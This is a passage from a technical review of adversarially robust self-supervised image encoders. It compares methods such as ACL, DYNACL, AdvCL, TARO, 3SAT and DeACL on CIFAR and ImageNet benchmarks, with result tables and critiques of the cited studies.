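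The choice of layers matters much less if the user fine-tunes the whole network on attacked images. Starting from the clean layers gave 82.46% clean and 52.36% robust accuracy, close to the result from the attacked layers. SimCLR, which is as fragile as the clean-layer encoder when both are frozen, reached only 49.97% robust accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The shared weights thus seem to retain some benefit from the attacked images that does not show up when the encoder is frozen with the clean layers.

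*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that it is unknown at test time whether an image is clean or attacked, so a user who keeps the encoder frozen cannot get the best result on both kinds. It would therefore be a mistake to report the 91.02% and the 44.22% as one system's performance. A publisher of such an encoder also has to state which layers to load, since the layers that are more accurate on clean images offer no protection against attacks.

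In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) train supervised networks with separate layers for clean and attacked images, then use the attacked layers for every test image. They also pull the representation of each attacked image towards that of its clean version. On CIFAR-10, separate layers raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.17% to 47.31%, and its clean accuracy from 86.25% to 87.13%.

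### Are the statistics really to blame?

Dual batch normalisation uses separate statistics ($\mu$, $\sigma$) and separate learned parameters ($\gamma$, $\beta$) for clean and attacked images. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated only one of these at a time in a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent, measured using the layers for attacked images. The last column is for networks trained and tested at the larger budget.

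| What is separate | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 | 0.48 |
| Statistics only | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 | 10.64 |
| Scales and offsets only | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 | 23.43 |
| Both | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 | 23.14 |

Separate scales and offsets recover almost the full benefit at both budgets, even with mixed statistics. Separate statistics recover most of the benefit at 8/255 but less than half at 16/255. Under PGD, the fully shared network in the first row looks about as robust as the others, but AutoAttack defeats it almost completely.

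The difference in statistics that Xie and Yuille observed comes partly from using different scales and offsets for clean and attacked images. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and offsets for both, the statistics nearly matched. They propose that clean accuracy and robustness are two tasks, and that a network needs some separate parameters for each. A network with two final linear classifiers and one shared set of normalisation layers had a similar split into an accurate mode and a robust one.

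Another remedy is to penalize the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, as in TRADES. This raised the fully shared network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 from 0.48% to 23.60%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%, so the network no longer had a separate, fragile solution for clean images.

### Transformers

Vision transformers are well suited to testing the two explanations because they normally use layer normalisation, which computes its mean and standard deviation from one input at a time. Clean images therefore cannot affect the statistics of attacked ones, so transformers do not need separate statistics, although they can still need separate parameters.

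*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) trained a vision transformer with labels on clean and attacked ImageNet images, with an attack budget of 4/255. When both kinds of image shared all parameters, the model had 82.37% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Separate layer normalisation scales and offsets for each kind gave a robust mode with 77.65% clean and 50.02% robust accuracy, and a clean mode with 83.63% clean and 0% robust accuracy.

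A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of vectors, called tokens, one of which is a learned "class token" that does not depend on the image. An even smaller change, using one class token for clean images and another for attacked images, added 768 parameters to a network of 86 million and gave 49.87% robust accuracy in the robust mode. Training on attacked images alone gave higher robust accuracy (56.19%).

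Because the two modes differ in so few parameters, a user can also blend them. Rebuffi and colleagues took a weighted average of the two class tokens and found that varying the weight between 0 and 1 smoothly traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy. This required running only one network. Averaging all the parameters of two independently trained networks failed.

*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) leaves the weights of DINOv2, a family of self-supervised transformers, unchanged and learns ten extra tokens. The training loss has one term for clean images and one for attacked images, and both pull the output towards the original encoder's output on the clean image. Clean and attacked images share the same tokens and the same normalisation. On the base-sized model, ImageNet accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.4% to 83.1%.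 The attacker in this test used the original encoder and did not know the tokens, so the result supports a defence that keeps the tokens secret. It does not show that a model that processes clean and attacked images in the same way can resist an attacker who has the whole system.

The defence in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) goes further than using two sets of layers by keeping a whole branch that never trains on attacked images. In its test on animal photographs, clean accuracy exceeded 90% in the versions with this branch but was 84.51% without it, slightly below the undefended encoder's 85.01%. Neither study pre-trains a transformer with ACL's dual-stream loss, so the evidence that such training needs separate parameters comes mainly from the supervised experiments.

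### How much weight for each part

ACL weights the clean and attacked losses equally. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, write the general form as

$$(1 + \omega) \, \ell_{attacked} + (1 - \omega) \, \ell_{clean}$$

where $\omega = 0$ gives ACL and $\omega = 1$ removes the clean term. DYNACL, the method of Luo and colleagues, raises $\omega$ in steps from 0 towards 2/3 while it makes the random alterations of the images milder. The encoder first learns general features from both kinds of image, and later training concentrates on robustness.

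Luo and colleagues tested several final values of $\omega$ in a version of DYNACL that ends with a short round of training on labels guessed by clustering. Keeping the weights equal throughout gave 77.83% clean accuracy and 44.81% accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising $\omega$ towards 2/3 gave 79.81% and 46.46%, and raising it towards 1 gave 80.46% and 46.01%. Clean accuracy rose as the clean term shrank, possibly because the final encoder uses the attacked layers, which the clean term never updates.

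The supervised transformer of Rebuffi and colleagues also did better with slightly more weight on attacked images. Reducing the clean share of the loss from 0.5 to 0.4 raised clean accuracy in the clean mode from 83.56% to 83.76%, and robust accuracy in the robust mode from 49.87% to 52.19%. Reducing it below 0.4 increased robustness further but lowered clean accuracy.

Waseda and colleagues set the weight of the attacked loss to the network's clean training accuracy in the previous epoch, so they don't have to choose it by hand. If the network classified 80% of the clean training images correctly, the attacked loss gets a weight of 0.8 and the clean loss 0.2. Measuring accuracy requires labels, so contrastive pre-training would need another measure of progress.

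## Where contrastive learning and robustness conflict

Contrastive learning and adversarial training often require opposite treatment of the same images, so reweighting the clean and attacked losses does not resolve the conflict. Contrastive learning relies on heavy cropping and recolouring, which make the training images very different from those an attacker will perturb. It also pulls the two members of a positive pair together, even when an attack has made one resemble a different image. Its negatives include photographs of the same class, but methods without negatives leave the attack with fewer targets.

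### Heavy augmentation

Supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually flips an image or shifts it by a few pixels. SimCLR alters images much more, and a crop may keep only a tenth of the picture. Luo and colleagues compared the altered training images with the unaltered test images using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between datasets. The distance was about six times as large with SimCLR's alterations as with the supervised ones, so robustness learned on the altered images may carry over poorly to whole photographs.

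They also measured the smallest per-pixel difference between two altered training images of different classes. With the supervised alterations it exceeds 16/255, so two perturbations of 8/255 cannot make images of different classes identical. With SimCLR's alterations it is close to zero, because photographs from different classes can contain plain black or white regions, and crops from those regions are identical. No encoder can therefore be perfectly robust on its own training data. However, this measurement depends on the closest pair among 50 altered copies of every image, so it does not show that blank crops are common enough to do much damage.

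Milder augmentations alone do not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues varied augmentation strength from $s = 0$ (only horizontal flips) to $s = 1$ (the full SimCLR augmentations). With ACL training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.62% at $s = 1$ and 41.79% at $s = 0.5$, compared with 46.23% for supervised adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell as the augmentations became milder, because contrastive learning relies on them to group images of the same class.

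DYNACL therefore changes the strength during training:

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \frac{K}{T}$$

Here $t$ is the current epoch, $T$ is the total number of epochs and $K$ is the length of each stage. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $K = 50$, the strength $s$ falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. The smallest permitted crop keeps $1 - 0.9s$ of the image, and the chance of a colour change is $0.8s$, so both augmentations become milder as $s$ falls.

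DYNACL++ adds a short stage after pre-training. It clusters the images by running k-means on the representations from the clean normalisation layers, and uses the clusters as labels. It then freezes the encoder and fits a linear classifier on top, using the normalisation layers for attacked images. Finally, it trains the whole network on attacked images with the TRADES loss. This stage takes about 25 epochs. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

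| Strength schedule | Cluster-label stage | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (ACL) | No | 79.32 | 37.62 |
| No | Yes | 77.40 | 43.24 |
| Yes (DYNACL) | No | 77.41 | 45.04 |
| Yes (DYNACL++) | Yes | 79.81 | 46.46 |

The schedule adds 7.4 points alone and the cluster labels add 5.6, but together they add only 8.8, so their gains overlap. DYNACL++ slightly outperforms basic supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10, though its clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower. On CIFAR-100 it reaches 20.05% under AutoAttack, compared with 23.27% for the supervised method.

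Supervised adversarial training also starts to lose robustness on test images after about 100 epochs, eventually dropping by 12 points. DYNACL seems to avoid this problem, as its robustness kept rising through 2,000 epochs. This may be because random views keep giving the network new information, whereas labels stop doing so once it has memorised them, but Luo and colleagues did not test the cause.

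### Attacking the whole image

A different way out is to keep the harsh alterations for the clean views and attack the unaltered photograph. AdvCL takes this route. Fan, Liu and colleagues, in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, wanted robustness that survives when the user adds only an ordinary linear classifier, trained on clean images. Their method uses four views of each image $x$: two random alterations $t_1(x)$ and $t_2(x)$, the attacked photograph $x + \delta$, and a high-frequency copy $x_h$. The training problem is

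$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{con}\left(t_1(x), t_2(x), x + \delta, x_h\right) + \lambda \, L_{cluster}$$

The contrastive loss covers every pair among the four views, and five PGD steps on the uncropped image raise it.

To make $x_h$, AdvCL takes the Fourier transform of the image, deletes every component within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum, and transforms the rest back. For a 32-by-32 image this removes about a fifth of the components, including those that encode overall brightness and broad patches of colour, and leaves edges and fine texture. Fan and colleagues chose this view because attacks tend to concentrate on high frequencies, which also help a network generalise.

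They tested one set of views at a time. All figures are CIFAR-10 linear-probe accuracies in per cent, with 20-step PGD as the attack.

| Views in the contrastive loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| One altered view attacked, the other clean | 77.07 | 42.12 |
| Both altered views attacked | 73.12 | 42.48 |
| Both altered views, attacked and clean | 74.22 | 43.51 |
| Whole image attacked, both altered views clean | 80.17 | 50.19 |
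| The same, plus a low-frequency copy | 79.83 | 49.51 |
| The same, plus a high-frequency copy | 80.85 | 50.45 |

Attacking the whole image accounts for nearly all the gain. The high-frequency view adds 0.26 points of robust accuracy, or 26 test images, which is too little to show that it helps.

The remaining part, $L_{cluster}$, addresses the mismatch between contrastive training, which teaches the encoder to tell images apart, and classification, which requires telling classes apart. AdvCL runs every training image through a separate encoder, in the main version a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet, and groups the results with k-means. It then uses the group numbers as labels for ordinary adversarial training alongside the contrastive loss. Because the right number of groups is unknown, AdvCL averages over five choices, from 2 to 500, each with its own linear classifier. Removing the cluster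 labels lowered robust accuracy from 50.45% to 48.89% and clean accuracy from 80.85% to 77.73%.

The robustness carries over to a probe trained on clean images. Training the probe on attacked images instead added only 1.6 points for AdvCL, compared with 3.6 for RoCL. AdvCL beat supervised adversarial training by six points under PGD, but by only 0.35 points under AutoAttack (42.57% to 42.22%).

It is also unclear how much AdvCL depends on ImageNet. Fan and colleagues found little difference when they built the groups with a SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10 instead of the ImageNet network (50.10% accuracy under PGD). When Luo and colleagues made the same change, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.57% to 37.46%, and clean accuracy fell by more than seven points. The different attacks cannot explain the drop in clean accuracy, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way.

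AdvCL takes 105 hours on one graphics card, compared with 32.7 for ACL and 29.4 for DYNACL. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* keeps the attack on cropped images but uses many crops of each photograph. It perturbs every crop independently and combines the crops into one representation.

### Identity confusion

AdvCL and RoCL both treat the attacked view as a positive for the clean views. In the earlier example of three images on a circle, image 1 is at 0 degrees and image 2 is at 60. If the attack moves a view of image 1 to 40 degrees, that view is closer to image 2 than to image 1. Training pulls it back towards 0 degrees, as intended. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so the same term also pulls the clean view of image 1 towards 40 degrees, and therefore towards image 2, while the negative term in the same loss pushes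 image 1 away from image 2.

Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, call this identity confusion. Their remedy is a loss that does not treat all pairs alike:

$$L = -\log \frac{\lambda^p \, e^{\mathrm{sim}^\alpha(z_i, z_j)/\tau}}{\lambda^p \, e^{\mathrm{sim}^\alpha(z_i, z_j)/\tau} + \sum_k \lambda^n_k \, e^{\mathrm{sim}^\alpha(z_i, z_k)/\tau}}$$

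The weight $\lambda^p$ applies to the positive pair, and $\lambda^n_k$ applies to the $k$-th negative. If all the weights are 1 and the similarity is symmetric, the loss reduces to ordinary InfoNCE.

The first version treats attacked views as "inferior positives". It splits the similarity into two one-sided parts:

$$\mathrm{sim}^\alpha(z_i, z_j) = \alpha \, \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z_i, z_j) + (1 - \alpha) \, \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z_j, z_i)$$

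In $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(a, b)$ the gradient reaches $a$ but not $b$, so only $a$ moves. The weight $\alpha$ sets how the movement is split between the two views and leaves the value of the similarity unchanged. Suppose $z_i$ is the clean view, $z_j$ is the attacked view, and a training step narrows the 40-degree gap between them by 10 degrees. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each view moves by 5 degrees. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the clean view moves by 2 degrees and the attacked view by 8.

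Yu and colleagues also vary $\alpha$ during training, raising it towards 0.5 as the distance between the clean and attacked representations shrinks. Once the encoder resists the attack, the attacked view no longer needs different treatment from any other altered copy.

The second version treats attacked views as hard negatives for the other images. It weights each negative pair by $e^{\mathrm{sim}/\tau}$, which puts more emphasis on the most similar pairs. At a temperature of 0.5, a negative with cosine similarity 0.8 ordinarily counts 3.3 times as much as one with similarity 0.2, and the extra weight raises this to 11 times.

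Yu and colleagues added both versions to RoCL and AdvCL without changing the rest of either method. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent, again under 20-step PGD.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 83.84 | 38.98 | 55.71 | 18.49 |
| With inferior positives | 87.63 | 41.46 | 59.30 | 21.34 |
| With hard negatives | 84.14 | 40.00 | 58.77 | 21.17 |
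| With both | 85.69 | 42.96 | 59.74 | 22.54 |
| AdvCL | 81.35 | 51.00 | 47.98 | 27.99 |
| With inferior positives | 82.37 | 52.33 | 49.48 | 28.84 |
| With hard negatives | 81.34 | 52.61 | 49.44 | 29.01 |
| With both | 83.15 | 52.65 | 50.59 | 29.12 |

The gains are consistent, and larger for RoCL than for AdvCL. After adversarial training of the whole network with labels, most of the gains on AdvCL shrink to about a point or less.

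A simpler test used only two clean views and one attacked view, with baseline accuracies of 78.90% clean and 50.27% robust. A fixed $\alpha$ below 0.5 raised clean accuracy to 81.29% and left robust accuracy unchanged. The varying $\alpha$ raised robust accuracy to 51.37% but lost most of the gain in clean accuracy. With the hard negatives added, the method matched AdvCL and took 101 seconds per epoch instead of 182.

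At the opposite extreme, $\alpha = 1$, where only the clean view moves, every image collapsed to the same representation. Yu and colleagues take this as confirmation that attacked views confused with other images pull the clean views towards those images. The collapse shows that moving clean views towards attacked ones is harmful, but not how often an attacked view crosses over to another image in ordinary training, where $\alpha$ is 0.5. They did not count such cases. Their histograms show that negative pairs lie farther apart with the new loss, which fits their explanation but would also fit a general improvement in the encoder.

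### Negatives of the same class

Giving the most similar negatives more weight also gives more weight to false negatives. Yu and colleagues correct for this by replacing the sum over negatives with

$$\frac{1}{1 - \pi}\left(\sum_k w_k \, e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau} - \frac{N}{M} \, \pi \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the assumed share of same-class images, $w_k$ is the similarity weight, and $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of negatives and positives. The first sum includes the false negatives. The second estimates their contribution, using the image's own positives as stand-ins for other members of its class, and subtracts it.

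On AdvCL, dropping this correction lowered robust accuracy by about 1.4 points. Keeping the correction but dropping the weights was worse, at 76.93% clean and 50.01% robust accuracy, below AdvCL with neither change. One possible reason is that two views of one photograph are more alike than two photographs of one class, so the correction subtracts too much unless the weights enlarge the first sum.

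Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, instead discard the most similar negatives. They argue that pushing every image away from every other spreads the representations evenly over the sphere, so classes take up wide, adjoining regions and many images end up near a boundary. For a self-supervised encoder on CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.19 times the distance within a class, compared with 1.98 times for an encoder trained with labels and the same kind of loss.

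Neither of those encoders was adversarially trained, and both were fragile at very small budgets. With a change of 1/255 per pixel, AutoAttack reduced the labelled encoder's accuracy to 24.3% and the self-supervised encoder's to 13.7%. On ImageNet, PGD at a quarter of 1/255 also reduced SimCLR's accuracy from 68.95% to 10.89%. BYOL, which has no negatives, fell from 74.56% to 32.61% and did slightly better than the supervised network. SwAV, which also has no negatives but forces images to spread evenly over a set of clusters, fell to 11.73%. This suggests that the even spread causes the fragility, and that negatives are one way to produce that spread. The CIFAR-10 comparison is harder to interpret because the labelled loss also pulls images of the same class together, so its advantage may not come from removing false negatives.

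The fix, Adaptive False Negative Cancellation, removes any negative whose similarity to the image exceeds a threshold $\rho$. Similarities mean little early in training, so $\rho$ starts at 0.99 and falls slowly to 0.7. Suppose an image has ten negatives at a temperature of 0.5, one from its own class with cosine similarity 0.8 and nine with similarity 0. The false negative then contributes 35% of the sum over negatives, so it accounts for a large part of both the attack and the training gradient. Late in training, when $\rho$ is below 0.8, the threshold removes it. The paper is inconsistent about how it treats the removed images. Its definition of the loss moves them to the positives, but the text warns that treating them as positives harms robustness.

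On SimCLR without adversarial training, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%, closing about half of the gap to the encoder trained with labels. Keeping $\rho$ fixed at 0.9 gave 17.4%. Gupta and colleagues then added the method to two kinds of adversarial training at 8/255 and averaged the results over five runs.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
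| RoCL | 86.0 | 43.6 | 40.8 |
| RoCL with cancellation | 87.9 | 45.9 | 43.1 |
| ACL | 86.2 | 41.2 | 39.8 |
| ACL with cancellation | 87.9 | 42.5 | 41.3 |

The gain of "about 5%" in Gupta and colleagues' abstract is relative, and amounts to between 1.3 and 2.3 percentage points at this budget. Their RoCL baseline is also unusual. Three other groups measured between 26% and 28% for RoCL under AutoAttack, so the improvement may differ on those groups' encoders. Gupta and colleagues did not report how many of the discarded images shared a class with the image in question. That figure would settle whether the method works for the reason they give, and it is easy to compute from CIFAR-10's labels.

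### Attacks when there are no negatives

BYOL and SimSiam have no false negatives, but an attack on their losses can only push a view away from its partner. Qi and Shah describe BYORL, a robust version of BYOL that trains on this attack. In *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022) argue that the attack is often ineffective because any direction away from the partner raises the loss, so the perturbed image usually lands far from a class boundary.

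They support this with a theorem stating that attacks without negatives produce smaller perturbations than contrastive attacks. The theorem does not hold for a per-pixel budget, because in the linear model it assumes, the strongest attack without negatives already changes every relevant pixel by the full $\epsilon$, the most the budget allows. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

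Their method, TARO, picks a target image for each view and moves the view towards it. The target is the image in the batch with the highest score

$$S(x, x') = H(p') + \cos(e, e')$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the encoder's representations of the two images and $p'$ is the predictor's output for the candidate. The method reads $p'$ as if it were a set of class scores and computes its entropy $H$, which is high when no score stands out. A good target is thus similar to the image and hard to classify. Before adding the two terms, TARO rescales them to a comparable size, and it excludes the image's own partner. The printed formula omits the minus sign of the entropy, although the text says that the rule prefers high entropy.

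The training loss then pulls together three pairs: the clean view with its attacked copy, the two attacked views with each other, and the second attacked view with the clean view. For RoCL and ACL, TARO keeps the negatives in the attack but pulls the view towards the target instead of pushing it away from its partner. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for a linear probe on a frozen ResNet-18.

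| Method | Attack in training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Untargeted | 72.65 | 16.20 | 0.01 |
| BYOL | TARO | 84.52 | 31.20 | 22.01 |
| SimSiam | Untargeted | 71.78 | 32.28 | 24.41 |
| SimSiam | TARO | 74.87 | 44.71 | 36.39 |
| RoCL | Untargeted | 78.14 | 42.89 | 27.19 |
| RoCL | TARO | 80.06 | 45.37 | 27.95 |
| ACL | Untargeted | 79.96 | 39.37 | 35.97 |
| ACL | TARO | 78.45 | 39.71 | 35.81 |

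The gains are large without negatives and close to zero for ACL, as expected if the negatives already supply directions. But the BYOL baseline looks too weak. Kim and colleagues reimplemented BYORL and acknowledge that the original paper reported 37.88% robust accuracy with the same number of attack steps on a somewhat larger network.

Most of the gain in robustness came from using a target at all, rather than from the rule for choosing it. With a random target from the batch, SimSiam reached 42.85% under PGD, so the scoring rule accounted for less than two of the 12 points gained. Scoring by similarity alone gave 44.59%. Scoring by entropy alone gave 40.35%, which is below the random choice, although it gave the best clean accuracy. For images of aeroplanes, about a third of the chosen targets were ships or birds, the two classes most easily confused with aeroplanes, compared with a fifth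 for a random choice. The search for targets adds less than 5% to the training time.

### 3SAT

A method from 2025 casts doubt on the idea that untargeted attacks are the problem. Fang, He and colleagues, in *3SAT*, build on BYOL and use an untargeted attack, but they apply it to the whole, unaltered image. Their loss is

$$\ell\left(t_1(x), t_2(x)\right) + s(t) \, \ell(x, x + \delta), \qquad s(t) = \max\left(0, \frac{t - W}{T - W}\right)$$

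where $\ell$ is BYOL's prediction error, $\delta$ raises $\ell(x, x + \delta)$ within the budget, and $s(t)$ is here the weight of the attacked loss. The weight is zero for the first $W$ epochs and then rises steadily to 1. Without this schedule training collapsed, since an image and its attacked copy are so alike that the encoder can satisfy the second term early on by ignoring its input.

With a linear probe, 3SAT reached 89.14% clean accuracy and 49.73% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. SimSiam with TARO's carefully chosen targets reached 36.39% under AutoAttack with the same architecture. The earlier attacks on BYOL and SimSiam may therefore have been weak largely because of the harsh augmentations they were built on. The comparison is not controlled, because 3SAT also uses the schedule, a moving-average target network and longer training.

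3SAT uses one set of normalisation layers for clean and attacked images. With separate layers, it reached 72.37% clean and 38.42% robust accuracy using the layers for attacked images, and 85.68% and 15.61% using the layers for clean images. This is the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found for ACL. A likely reason is that 3SAT's second term ties each attacked image to its clean version. In supervised training, a similar penalty allowed Zhang, Zhang and colleagues to share the layers without losing robustness.

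The method also takes less compute than DYNACL because it attacks one image per step instead of two views. With five PGD steps, each training step takes 14 forward or backward passes instead of 24. The warm-up is more important on harder data. On CIFAR-100, a warm-up of 200 epochs of clean training raised clean accuracy from 51.06% to 57.89% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.96% to 28.04%. Longer warm-ups changed robust accuracy by about a point in either direction.

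Fang and colleagues report 93.55% clean accuracy and 66.79% accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarially fine-tuning the whole network with labels. The best supervised ResNet-18 they compare with reaches 55.54% under AutoAttack, and the other self-supervised methods reach between 45% and 51% after the same kind of fine-tuning. Adversarial fine-tuning normally lowers clean accuracy, so it is hard to see how 25 epochs of it could raise clean accuracy while also adding 17 points to the frozen encoder's robustness. The linear-probe result is the better guide to what attacking whole images contributes.

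## Learning robustness from a clean teacher encoder

DYNACL and AdvCL try to balance contrastive learning and adversarial training within a single training run. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates them into two runs. Its method, DeACL, first trains a self-supervised encoder without attacks. It then freezes that encoder and uses it as the teacher of a second encoder, the student, which learns to reproduce the teacher's representations of clean images while keeping its own representations stable under attack.

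### The student's loss

The first stage is SimCLR, for 1,000 epochs. The frozen teacher $f_1$ then gives every image $x$ a target vector $f_1(x)$, which does the job of a label. The student $f_2$ minimises

$$L = -\cos(f_2(x), f_1(x)) - \lambda \cos(f_2(x'), f_2(x))$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image and $\lambda = 2$. As in TRADES, one term rewards good output on clean images and the other penalises any change under attack. Training the student to match $f_2(x')$ directly to the teacher's vector worked less well.

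The attack takes five PGD steps within 8/255 to push $f_2(x')$ away from the teacher's vector rather than the student's own. Suppose the teacher places an image at 0 degrees and the student places it at 10. Moving the student's representation to 20 degrees helps the attack, but an equally large move back to 0 does not. The attack therefore has a direction even at the clean image, except at the start of training if the student begins as an exact copy of the teacher.

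### Why it needs no negatives

A student that gave every image the same vector would minimize the second term but not the first, because the teacher's vectors differ from image to image. Take two images that the teacher places 60 degrees apart, and suppose an attack can turn a representation by 10 degrees. A student that copies the teacher has a loss of $-1 - 2\cos 10° = -2.97$ per image. A student that puts both images midway between the two targets has a loss of $-\cos 30° - 2 = -2.87$, which is worse. If the attack could turn representations by 30 degrees, the copying student's loss would rise to −2.73, and the constant output would have the lower loss. The targets therefore discourage collapse but don't rule it out, and they discourage it more strongly the more stable the student already is.

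Without negatives, each image's loss depends only on that image, so a batch attack would gain nothing over an instance-wise one.

Separate stages can also use different settings. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of using settings from contrastive training in the second stage, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a linear probe. Weight decay is a penalty that shrinks the weights at each update. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

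| Second stage | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeACL | 80.17 | 53.95 | 45.31 |
| With the low weight decay of RoCL and ACL | 81.88 | 40.45 | 34.77 |
| With a projection head | 78.80 | 50.60 | 42.48 |
| With negatives | 72.19 | 39.32 | 34.18 |
| With SimCLR's heavy augmentation | 48.12 | 17.43 | 6.93 |

Heavy augmentation reduces robustness by far the most. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.62% when only the attacked images were heavily augmented and 34.47% when only the clean ones were. This fits the view that an encoder learns little about whole photographs from attacks built on harsh crops. DeACL's PGD score also overstates its robustness, since it is almost nine points higher than its AutoAttack score.

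The choice of teacher matters less. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.29% with a MoCo v2 teacher, 44.14% with BYOL and 41.31% with Barlow Twins, which uses no negatives and trains an encoder's outputs to be uncorrelated.

### What the two stages cost

A five-step PGD attack takes five forward and backward passes through the network, and the weight update takes a sixth. Contrastive learning needs about 1,000 epochs, and a single-stage method runs the attack in every one, with ACL attacking two views of each image. DeACL attacks images only in its second stage, which lasts 100 epochs.

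The pass counts for each method come from *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024), a successor to DeACL. The last column gives the training time Zhang and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18, in days on one graphics card.

| Method | Epochs with attacks | Passes per image | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 1,000 | 6,000 | 3.18 |
| ACL | 1,000 | 12,000 | 2.65 |
| AdvCL | 1,000 | 13,000 | 12.60 |
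| DeACL | 100 | 1,700 | 0.45 |
| ProFeAT | 100 | 1,800 | not measured |

DeACL's total is 1,000 passes for the teacher plus 700 for the student. This counts one teacher pass per epoch, although SimCLR processes two views of each image. Counting both views would raise the total to 2,700, still less than a quarter of ACL's. Running times are a rougher guide to computation than passes, since RoCL took longer than ACL despite using half as many passes, and published times for ACL on CIFAR-10 range from about 33 to 64 hours.

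Training the teacher now takes most of the compute, so shorter attacks save little. Cutting ProFeAT's attack from five steps to two removes about 300 of its 1,800 passes. On CIFAR-100 this lowered clean accuracy from 61.05% to 60.43% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.89% to 26.23%. Training the teacher for 500 epochs instead of 1,000 removes 500 passes, and it lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 0.7 points. If a good encoder is already public, there is no need to train a teacher. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) starts from large public encoders and hardens them with DeACL's loss.

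### Training on a chosen subset

Single-stage training can also become cheaper by using fewer images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, run ACL on the full dataset for 100 epochs, then continue on 5% to 20% of it and choose a new subset every 20 epochs. Their criterion needs no labels. It is the distance between an image's clean representation and its representation after a distance attack, summed over a small held-out set. The selection works as follows:

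1. Compute the gradient of the ACL loss for every batch in the training set.
2. Compute the gradient of the held-out distance.
3. Add the batch whose gradient has the largest dot product with the held-out gradient. A training step on this batch should reduce the distance most.
4. Take that step in a copy of the network, and return to step 2 until the subset is full.

To limit the compute needed for selection, they use only the gradients of the projection head and a three-step attack. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes that comes with many unlabelled images. Accuracy is measured with a linear probe and given in per cent.

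| Training data after the first 100 epochs | Hours | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 74.4 | 71.16 | 33.21 |
| Chosen 20% | 22.6 | 70.26 | 30.09 |
| Random 20% | 19.4 | 66.61 | 27.09 |
| Chosen 5% | 13.1 | 66.77 | 26.99 |
| Random 5% | 10.9 | 62.86 | 22.00 |

A chosen 5% does as well as a random 20% and takes two-thirds of the time. But even the chosen 20% loses three points of robust accuracy.

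The method also made ACL feasible on ImageNet, with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Training on a selected 5% of them took 111.8 hours on four graphics cards, compared with an estimated 650.2 hours for the whole set. With a linear probe on CIFAR-10, the resulting encoder had 22.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained on a random subset had 15.89%. Xu and colleagues never trained on the whole set, so the accuracy lost by using the subset is unknown. They also prove a bound on how far their greedy search can fall short of the best subset, but the bound loosens as more images are selected, so the experiments are better evidence.

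*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* shortens single-stage training in a different way. It uses "free" adversarial training, in which one gradient computation updates both the weights and the perturbation, and takes 16 crops of each image so that ten epochs are enough. Training took 97 minutes, compared with 934 for an adversarial version of SimCLR. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 75.88% clean accuracy and 33.34% accuracy under PGD. Its robust accuracy was about twice that of its SimCLR baseline (16.81%), but well below the 42.87% that ACL reached under PGD in the DeACL experiments.

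### What a fragile teacher passes on

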